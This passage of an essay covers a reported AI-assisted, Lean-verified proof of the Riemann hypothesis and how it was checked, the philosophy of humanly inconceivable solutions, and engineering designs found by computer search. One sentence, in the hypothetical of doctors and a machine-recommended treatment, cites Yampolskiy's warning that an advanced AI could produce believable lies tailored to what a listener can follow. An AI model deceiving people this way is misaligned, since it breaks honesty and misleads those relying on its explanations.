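- it is possible to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty;
- if a chosen relation links two objects, one may treat them as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

Mathematicians use all of these routinely.

The checkers also had to confirm that the final theorem was the intended one, since a proof about some other function named "zeta" would be no use. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could still be wrong, and no kernel can detect that. But Loeffler and Stoll's project also included a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, an established result about primes in regular sequences, and it would be surprising if faulty definitions had allowed that proof.

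Finally, the kernel might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Sutherland ran the proof through some of these versions. One, nanoda, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. In a third, lean4lean, five modules at first hit a limit on the number of steps, then passed when he raised the limit. The checks also covered an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

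On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes as expressing "full confidence". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This slightly overstates the case, because a mistake in the definitions would get past all of them, but it is hard to think of a long proof with better evidence of correctness.

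The certificate covers the generalised hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. The extension's code also compiles, but it assumes three further statements that are supposed to be published theorems. At the start of December, someone still had to confirm that these statements match what the publications prove, so the extension had weaker support than the original.

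The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for a solution only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predated AI and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could have the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

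### Results with shorter or weaker checks

Some mathematical claims need no such machinery. In a footnote to its August account of the failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic reports that Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that dates from 1939. A polynomial map takes a point and produces a new one using only addition and multiplication. An example is

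$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant of the polynomial map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2, y)$ measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, and it equals 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2, v)$, undoes the first. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

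A single map with a constant determinant but no inverse would refute this. A checker can differentiate the polynomials, multiply out the determinant and see whether everything except a constant cancels. If the map sends two different points to the same place, it has no inverse. A counterexample has to pass both tests. The map $(x^2, y)$ passes the second, because it sends both $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, but fails the first, because its determinant is $2x$, which is not constant. If a counterexample's polynomials are short enough, a student could check it in an afternoon without knowing how Claude came up with it.

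The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, are a harder case. One of the Clay Institute's problems is whether a smooth flow can ever break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved it, in 88 hours according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Almost a month later, mathematicians were still checking whether the proof was correct. In December it was still less trusted than the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report retold in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

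In October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts at once. It warned that results it had not formalised could contain errors, and CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) notes that OpenAI has already retracted some because of mistakes. Experts must check any manuscript without a formal proof, and they take much longer to read hundreds of manuscripts than a model takes to write them.

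A proof can also be readable without being fully confirmed. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes, with a stronger claim than OpenAI's. Mathematicians can read it in the usual way. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had yet to release at the time. Readers therefore could not fully confirm the argument. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, by contrast, were verified before they were understood.

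### What a proof is worth if nobody understands it

Mathematicians were already arguing about this fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), that no mathematician could survey the proof, meaning read it through and see that it worked. People who accepted the theorem were trusting that a computer had run correctly, as a scientist relies on an experiment. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof.

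Tymoczko's point still stands in principle, since the Riemann certificate also relies on computers having run correctly, but it is a much smaller worry than it was. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written specially for one theorem, whereas Lean's kernel is small, general and in constant use. The four-colour theorem itself has had a formal proof since 2005. Human checking is also fallible, and sometimes it isn't available. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people who formalise mathematics to check one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew his area well enough to vouch for it. They confirmed the proof after half a year.

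William Thurston, another Fields medallist, raised a different objection that better software can't resolve. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics, not by how many theorems they produce. By this standard, a certified proof that nobody understands has achieved very little so far.

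Terence Tao, whom many consider the best living mathematician, likewise acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof. He compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was excited that the problem had a solution and wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, but he was somewhat disappointed that the proof came from AI and that, as far as he could tell, nobody fully understood it. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

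Eugenia Cheng goes further and doesn't count the result as mathematics. She compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. The comparison is apt if the point is the climb, but some mathematicians want the theorem for what they can build on it.

The best reply to Thurston is that a proof can settle other questions even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and more that assume the generalised version. Once either hypothesis is certain, so are the results that assume it. For example, if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, we can test whether a number $n$ is prime by running a quick calculation for each whole number up to $2(\ln n)^2$. For a number of about a hundred digits, that means roughly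 106,000 calculations, whereas trial division would mean trying every prime up to about $10^{50}$.

The practical gain is limited, because another reasonably fast test has been available since 2002 and needs no unproved assumption. Programmers could also use the conditional test before November if they accepted the small risk that the hypothesis was false. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

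The value of a bare fact depends partly on how surprising it is. Most mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so learning that it is true changed their opinions very little. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, shows that a general claim is false, so people can stop trying to prove it, even if the counterexample explains nothing.

In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed separate. Solving the problem was in effect an easily recognised proxy for finding those new ideas. The proxy worked well when only people could solve such problems, because whoever found a proof had to understand the new ideas and would usually explain them, whereas a machine can produce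 a proof without explaining it.

However, people may be able to get the explanation afterwards, as they have before on a smaller scale. After Claude's attempt failed in the summer, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed its partial result by a more intuitive route, and then went further than Claude had. He compared Claude's work to big machines digging up a treasure at an archaeological site, where people would normally dig carefully to learn how it got there. His own work suggests that people can sometimes still recover the explanation, which counts against Tao's comparison with strip-mining. But the Riemann proof is far longer, and Lamzouri's case doesn't settle whether every proof can eventually be explained this way.

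The length of the original also exaggerates its difficulty. An analysis of the code found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions. Claude wrote all the code, and people directed it. Sernau says he got good results by expanding the definitions into one long, flat proof, looking for simplifications across all of it, and then packing it up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

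One of these versions is compact, with about 76,000 lines of code. It proves the same five theorems as the original and has passed independent checks. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. It is as good as the original by every standard in this dispute and better by some, so people can agree that it is better even if they disagree about what proofs are for.

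The other version has about 300,000 lines and comes with guides for human readers. It is better than the compact version for learning from the code, but not for someone who only wants to confirm the theorem. Rubinstein has also written an account of the ideas in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. Its 22 November version is 265 pages long and still has gaps, so it is much worse evidence that the hypothesis is true than any of the Lean proofs, though it is probably a better explanation than they are.

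Mathematicians can agree on these facts and still rank the proofs differently, much as Thomas Kuhn thought scientists with the same values can rank theories differently. Someone who wants certainty would put Masullo's unfinished draft last, but someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true might read it first, because a person worked through all of it and can answer questions about it.

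## Whether some solutions are closed to the human mind

Nobody fully understood the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it, but mathematicians soon began to explain it, and they may well succeed. They could never understand a humanly inconceivable solution, however much help and time they had. Philosophers have argued about whether such truths exist since long before machines began proving theorems.

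Three different obstacles can stop people from understanding a solution, and the debate often runs them together:

- The solution is too long to survey, though it uses only familiar ideas. At one step per second, a proof with a trillion steps would take nearly 32,000 years to read.
- The reader lacks a concept but could learn it, as a child who has never met fractions can.
- The reader lacks a concept and no teaching could supply it. Nobody will ever get a dog to understand prime numbers.

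A solution would clearly be humanly inconceivable if it relied on a concept that nobody could teach us. It is less clear whether length alone could make a solution inconceivable, since the definition allows the reader as much time as they like.

### Arguments that some solutions are closed

The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, suggests that a full understanding of physics may need concepts people aren't aware of, much as a monkey isn't aware of Darwinism. Thomas Nagel made a similar argument in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, but compared people with other people. His target was the view that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Going by the account in Edward (2009), *Nagel on Conceivability*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

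1. Some people never develop beyond a mental age of nine, and there are truths they can't grasp but other adults can.
2. There could be beings whose minds are as far above ordinary adults' as those adults' minds are above a nine-year-old's.
3. So there could be truths that these beings grasp and ordinary adults never could.

The second premise is the weakest because it assumes that the same type of gap could occur again at a higher level. Reading is a counterexample, since someone who can't read can't get through any book, but a slow reader can get through any book that a fast reader can. Perhaps ordinary adults are already like slow readers. Edward also objects that Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, and never addresses his opponents' reasons for denying them. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

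Edward's own, better example is a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will, except in simple positions. The explanation needs only concepts the child already has, such as "king" and "move", so a mind can be closed to a truth even if it has all the concepts involved.

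The child's difficulty is like that of a solution that is too long, even though the checkmate takes only four moves. If the losing player has 30 possible replies after each of the first three moves, a full explanation covers up to 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. A patient child could check these one at a time and become certain that the checkmate was there without seeing how the attack worked as a whole.

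The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology instead. The mind is a biological organ, he reasons, and the structure of any such organ limits what it can do, so some questions have answers the mind can't reach. He calls these questions mysteries, to distinguish them from problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that he considers it a truism that the mind has such limits.

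The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion also requires that people can't work around the brain's limits. People can run only so fast, yet they can cross the Atlantic in seven hours by plane. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that it is still unclear exactly how our genes constrain science, and that this vagueness often leads to an unwarranted belief in cognitive closure.

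### McGinn on consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show that one particular solution is out of reach. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. He applied this to the question of how a brain, which consists of cells that individually feel nothing, produces conscious experience. His argument is roughly this:

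1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People form concepts of consciousness by introspection, which means attending to their own experience. They form concepts of the brain by perceiving it and theorising about what they perceive.
3. Introspection acquaints people with experience but not with how it depends on the brain.
4. Perception acquaints them only with things laid out in space, and a theory that explains those things never needs the property that explains consciousness.
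5. So people can't form a concept of that property.

The fourth premise looks the weakest. Researchers don't have to theorise from observations of the brain alone. A patient who is awake during brain surgery can describe what she feels while the surgeon stimulates one area after another, and a theory could try to explain how her reports fit with the observations of her brain. McGinn would reply that such a theory still needs a concept that neither introspection nor perception can supply. But he also admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either, and he uses this to explain how a very different mind could solve the problem. People have mathematical concepts too, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't form the missing concept in the same way.

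McGinn distinguishes absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve a problem, from relative closure, where only some minds can't, as armadillos can't do arithmetic. A machine could find a humanly inconceivable solution only if the closure is relative. McGinn leaves open which sort applies to consciousness, but he thinks our descendants won't solve that problem, however large their brains become, if they still form their concepts through perception and introspection. If he is right, a superintelligence would need a new way of forming concepts as well as greater intelligence.

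Nagel finds the link between mind and brain just as baffling, but he thinks people might yet develop the concept they need to understand it, whereas McGinn thinks they never can. In a later paper, *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel calls an intelligible view of the link inconceivable "at the moment" and takes this as a sign that our present concepts are inadequate. People would be equally baffled whether Nagel or McGinn was right, so their bafflement is poor evidence for choosing between the two views.

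### Yampolskiy on explaining a machine's decisions

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues directly about superintelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims. Some decisions of such a machine will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and for some decisions no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. His main argument for the first claim treats explaining as a kind of compression:

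1. A useful explanation must be simpler than the full model and data behind the decision, but must keep everything relevant to it.
2. Producing one is therefore a case of lossless compression, which means shortening a message in such a way that someone can recover all of it.
3. Some messages can't be shortened without loss.
4. So some decisions have no useful and fully accurate explanation.

The third premise is a theorem, and it only takes counting to prove it. There are eight messages of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter ones, including the empty message. If every three-digit message had a shorter version, two of them would have to share one, and nobody could tell which was meant. In general there are $2^N$ messages of length $N$, but only

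$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$$

shorter ones.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because an explanation can keep everything relevant to one decision without allowing anyone to recover the whole model. Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage lender whose system looks at a hundred features of an applicant. He says that an explanation in terms of the top one or two would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed. But suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone who gets at least 60. An applicant has 10 points for her income and debts, and none of the other 98 features can add more than half a point. She can't get more than 10 + 49 = 59, so it is accurate to say that her income and debts ruled her out, whatever her other features were. A neural network is much harder to summarise than a sum, and some of its decisions may have no short explanation like this,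 but the counting argument doesn't show that.

Yampolskiy's other example supports the same conclusion. He says that a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation fully justifies the move, even though it leaves out how the program found it. People who want to judge a solution usually need a justification more than a history of the machine's computations.

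To support his second claim, he points out that proofs can be too long to survey or too complex to understand, which seems right. His suggestion that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach is less convincing, because IQ scores compare people with each other and don't measure how hard a concept is. He also cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved in a given system. But a machine that reasons within that system can't prove them either, so the theorem doesn't give an example of a machine having an explanation that people can't follow.

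### Davidson on thoughts nobody could interpret

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that the idea of radically alien concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asks what could convince us that a creature was speaking a language we could never translate. To treat its noises as speech, we have to credit it with beliefs and intentions. But we can't identify its detailed beliefs without interpreting what it says, and we can only begin to interpret it by assuming that it is right about most things. If we could make nothing of the noises, we would have as much reason to think they weren't speech as to think they were speech we couldn't translate.

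Davidson considers an obvious objection. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Plutonian would then seem to be an untranslatable language. He replies that we would need to know that the Saturnians really were translating. If they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

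This is a good argument against a mind whose thoughts are all closed to us, but a superintelligent machine would probably not have such a mind. Language models write in human languages, and most of their output is intelligible. Davidson allows that translation can fail in places, because what we do understand lets us see what has gone wrong. A machine could explain nearly all of a solution in plain English and then reach a point that no human could follow.

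People may also recognise a solution without interpreting anything. If a machine produces a vaccine and the disease disappears, that is evidence that the machine has solved the problem, even if no one understands its reasoning. Davidson's argument is about attributing thoughts, so it doesn't apply to a vaccine.

Edward finds another gap in Davidson's argument. In Edward's chess example, the child can't understand the explanation even though it is in the child's own language. Superior beings might likewise state a truth that translates perfectly into English but that no human could understand. So Davidson could be right that every truth is translatable, and some solutions could still be inconceivable to humans.

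### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he claims that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being can. He argues from the fact that a slow general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run every program that a fast one can. Deutsch holds that thinking is a type of computation, so an alien or a machine could outdo people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

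The fact about computers is well established, but it applies only to outputs, not to understanding. The same is true of the argument that quality of thought reduces to speed. To reach a conclusion about understanding, Deutsch must also assume that the ability to explain things doesn't come in levels, some able to explain more than others, and that people already have all of it. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about minds and doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

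Yampolskiy partly agrees with Deutsch. He concedes that people and superintelligent machines may belong to the same class of computer in theory, given infinite time, but insists that they won't in practice. Nagel could also accept much of what Deutsch says. If people could understand a solution only after enlarging their brains, Nagel would no longer count them as "us", because on Edward's reading "us" covers only minds roughly equal to Nagel's own. To this extent, Nagel and Deutsch disagree about who counts as human, and both could accept that a person with an ordinary brain would never understand the solution.

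### What tools and other people can add

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing being unable to produce a true theory of something with having the true theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Its corners correspond to the lists of four digits that are each 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in one digit, so each corner has four edges. Each edge has two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

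This is a fair complaint about the passages in which McGinn argues from how confused people feel. However, his argument about introspection and perception concerns which concepts people can form at all, so it needs a separate reply. Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't shown that the mind is open to everything. Their distinction even allows for solutions that humans can't conceive, since people could have a correct theory and use it every day without ever grasping it.

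Boudry, Vlerick and Edis are more optimistic about what humans can grasp, too. They accuse believers in closure of considering only a single unaided brain, when scientists have writing, mathematics, computers and colleagues. They imagine aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then.

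Physicists also get better at grasping strange theories. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum mechanics must trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they calculate it. Analogies help, and people can build one on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which had once seemed bizarre itself until Newton explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain. If understanding does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get harder and harder rather than stop abruptly.

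How much this helps depends on the obstacle. A thousand people who never slept could read the proof with a trillion steps in about 32 years, and together they could vouch for every step. Boudry and colleagues would call this collective understanding, and they say that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson. But if a solution needs a concept that no human can acquire, adding more people doesn't help.

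Their case rests on the claim that no concept is unteachable, or at least that nobody has found one. They say that anyone who believes a problem is a mystery should show that no possible combination of tools and people would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, but nobody could show the opposite for every problem either, and they accept that some theories may never be fully understood. Their demand is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but a weak reason to think that every problem has a solution we can understand.

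### How a stronger system shortens a proof

Length is also less of a fixed obstacle than it seems, because the length of a proof depends on what the reader is willing to assume. In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger logical system can shorten some proofs by as much as anyone likes. Let $\ell_S(A)$ be the length of the shortest proof of a theorem $A$ in a system $S$, and let $S'$ be a suitable stronger system. Then for any function $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, there are theorems for which

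$$\ell_S(A) > f(\ell_{S'}(A)).$$

A sentence that refers to itself shows how this is possible. Let $S$ be a standard system of arithmetic, and let $G$ be the sentence "$S$ contains no proof of this sentence with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols."

1. Suppose $G$ is false. Then $S$ contains a proof of $G$ with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols.
2. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, so $S$ can also prove that this short proof exists. That amounts to proving that $G$ is false.
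3. $S$ then proves both $G$ and its opposite, so it is inconsistent.
4. So if $S$ is consistent, $G$ is true.

A stronger system with "$S$ is consistent" as an extra axiom can turn this reasoning into a proof of manageable length. $S$ can also prove $G$, by checking every string of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols and showing that none proves $G$. But since $G$ is true, every proof of it in $S$ has at least $10^{100}$ symbols, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

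The reasons for $G$ are easy to follow with one more assumption, which anyone who relies on $S$ presumably believes already, but a reader who insisted on working in $S$ might conclude that they were beyond any human. An impossibly long proof may therefore only mean that people haven't yet learned the right idea. But Gödel's result doesn't guarantee such an idea for every long proof, and the reader has to accept the new axiom. If a machine gave a short proof from an axiom that no human had any reason to believe, people could check every step and still not know whether the conclusion was true.

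### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their own theories. They often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they have considered, but this is good evidence only if they have considered all the serious rivals. Stanford argues that later scientists accepted theories that nobody had conceived of earlier, even though the earlier evidence would have supported them just as well. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

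Several of Stanford's examples concern heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a parent's body causes the child to resemble it. Francis Galton suggested instead that parent and child resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Stanford argues that Darwin never properly conceived of this possibility, although it was compatible with what Darwin knew and is much closer to what biologists now believe.

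If Stanford is right, we should expect many unconceived solutions, and a machine that searched more widely than people do might find some of them. But his evidence doesn't support the claim that some solutions are inconceivable to humans. He can show that scientists missed a theory only if someone thought of it later, so all his examples are theories that humans could conceive.

For the same reason, the record can't show that there are no closed theories. Boudry and colleagues point to ideas that once seemed absurd and that people now find easy, such as the moving Earth, but these are also cases where people succeeded. History gives us good reason to doubt anyone who says a particular idea is beyond human understanding, but we can't infer from it how many ideas are.

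### What each side implies for a machine's solution

Suppose a machine recommends a new treatment, and when doctors ask why it works, the only answer they get is that no human could understand the reason. If Deutsch is right, this answer is false because people could follow the explanation with enough time and help, so the doctors should keep asking for it and become suspicious if it never comes. But if McGinn's view of consciousness also holds for some medical facts, the answer might be true.

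The doctors can't tell from their own confusion which of these situations they are in. A clear explanation wouldn't settle it either. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could produce believable lies fitted to what a particular listener can follow. If the doctors wrongly decide that the reason is beyond them, they will stop looking for something they could have understood. If they wrongly decide that they can understand it, and refuse to use the treatment until they do, patients may die. It seems best to judge the treatment by the evidence on whether it works, and to keep looking for the explanation separately.

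This is only possible because the benefit is familiar. The doctors know what recovery is, even if they have no idea how the treatment causes it. Judging a result would be harder if people needed a concept they could never acquire to see why it was good. A four-year-old can tell that a medicine has stopped her earache without knowing how it works, but she can't see why her parents put money into a pension instead of buying her a bicycle. She has to take their word that this is sensible.

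## Engineering designs found by machine search

Engineers are usually better placed than the four-year-old and the pension, because they decide what a design is for before they look for one and can then measure how well it works. They can therefore leave the looking to a computer. Such a search needs four things:

1. candidates, meaning a way of writing down every design under consideration, usually as a list of numbers or instructions;
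2. an objective function, which gives each candidate a score;
3. variation, which makes new candidates by changing old ones slightly or combining parts of two;
4. selection, which keeps the candidates with the best scores and drops the rest.

The computer then repeats the scoring, selection and variation, often thousands of times. A person could do the same by hand with paper planes by folding ten, throwing them, keeping the two that flew furthest and folding ten slightly altered copies of those. After enough rounds the planes would fly well, even if the person knew no aerodynamics. But people still decide what counts as a candidate and how to score it, so a search limited to paper planes will never produce a kite, and one that scores only distance will not favour planes that land gently.

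### A bent wire in orbit

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission (ST5). Each needed an antenna for the X band, a range of radio frequencies around 8 gigahertz. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues at NASA used evolutionary search to find the antenna's shape. Each candidate was a set of instructions for bending a wire, and was scored using a simulation of how the wire would radiate. The winning shapes looked like bent paper clips and had none of the symmetry an antenna designer would have given them.

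*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a short NASA document, reports that the team used two algorithms, which represented antennas differently and had different objective functions, and built the best antenna from each. While the team was testing these antennas for flight, the mission's requirements changed. The team altered the algorithms slightly, mostly in the objective functions, and within a month had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of the new designs flew, and when the document was written it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

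The first antennas worked just as well after the change, but they were no longer the best ones for the mission because the standard had changed. The evolved antenna did well by the new standard. In the team's tests, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas that a contractor had designed. The team measured these efficiencies on real hardware, so the results didn't depend on trusting the search.

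People understand the antenna in the sense that anyone with the right software can calculate how it will behave, because the equations that govern radio waves are well known. But probably the best available explanation for the angle of a particular bend is that other angles scored worse.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested candidate circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a user can rewire with software. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified how to wire them for each candidate.

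The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one, and many people thought it couldn't be done without one. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. For each circuit, the computer played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the difference between the average output voltages. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining good strings and flipping two or three digits in each. The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts regardless of the tone. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation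 2,800 it nearly worked, and from about generation 4,100 it appeared perfect. Thompson worked on something else during the two to three weeks it took to run all 5,000 generations.

He then tried to find out how the final circuit worked. By fixing the output of one cell after another, he found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed them. They must have affected the others by some route besides the ordinary wiring. Thompson suggested the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours, but did not establish which. Engineers normally avoid such effects because they make a circuit too hard to analyse. The search did not penalise them, since only the voltages counted towards the score.

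So Thompson could see that the circuit worked without knowing how, much like the surgeons who used ether. This gap in understanding also had a practical drawback. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but when he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

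A conventional circuit with a clock would have used more parts but worked on any chip of the same type. Thompson's circuit was better in size and worse in robustness, but he had only asked for a circuit that worked on that corner of that chip. He planned to make robustness a requirement by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

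Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them with an interferometer, which splits a laser beam, sends each half down a separate four-kilometre arm and compares the halves when they return. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. The search is difficult because even one laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances, reflectivities and other parameters to adjust.

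The researchers' solution was a template, a grid of beam splitters with four mirrors around each. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the search can remove a part by adjusting a number. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such numbers. Because one layout can change gradually into another, the computer can calculate which small adjustments will improve the score instead of guessing.

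Their program, Urania, began with thousands of mostly random settings and improved a thousand at a time. It chose the better designs more often, nudged them at random so that they wouldn't get stuck, and stripped out parts that made no difference. In simplified form, it tried to make this number as small as possible:

$$L = \int_{f_0}^{f_1} \log S(f)\, df + \alpha\, P_{\text{damage}} + \beta\, P_{\text{bleach}}.$$

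$S(f)$ is the detector's noise at frequency $f$ divided by its response to a gravitational wave, so a small value means a sensitive detector. The other terms are penalties for sending too much laser power through the optics or onto the light sensors. The researchers set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

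The computer search found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO, in simulation. The comparison was fair because Krenn and colleagues first had the computer tune Voyager's parts for each range of frequencies, so any remaining advantage had to come from a new layout. For the signal just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can pick up signals from four times as far away covers about 64 times the volume of space, and the researchers estimate that this design could observe such events almost 69 times as often.

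These figures include quantum noise and laser noise but leave out thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirrors. When the researchers simplified some of the designs and calculated their thermal noise, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths. They then raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari estimates a much smaller gain for the existing observatory: with the machine's ideas, LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along. That is still a lot for an instrument that thousands of people had been thinking about for forty years.

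Nobody has built one of these detectors, so the evidence that they work comes from a simulator that physicists trust for conventional designs. Another of Krenn's programs proposed an unfamiliar way to entangle particles of light that have never interacted. Krenn was at first convinced it must be wrong, but a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, a stricter test than simulation, and it worked.

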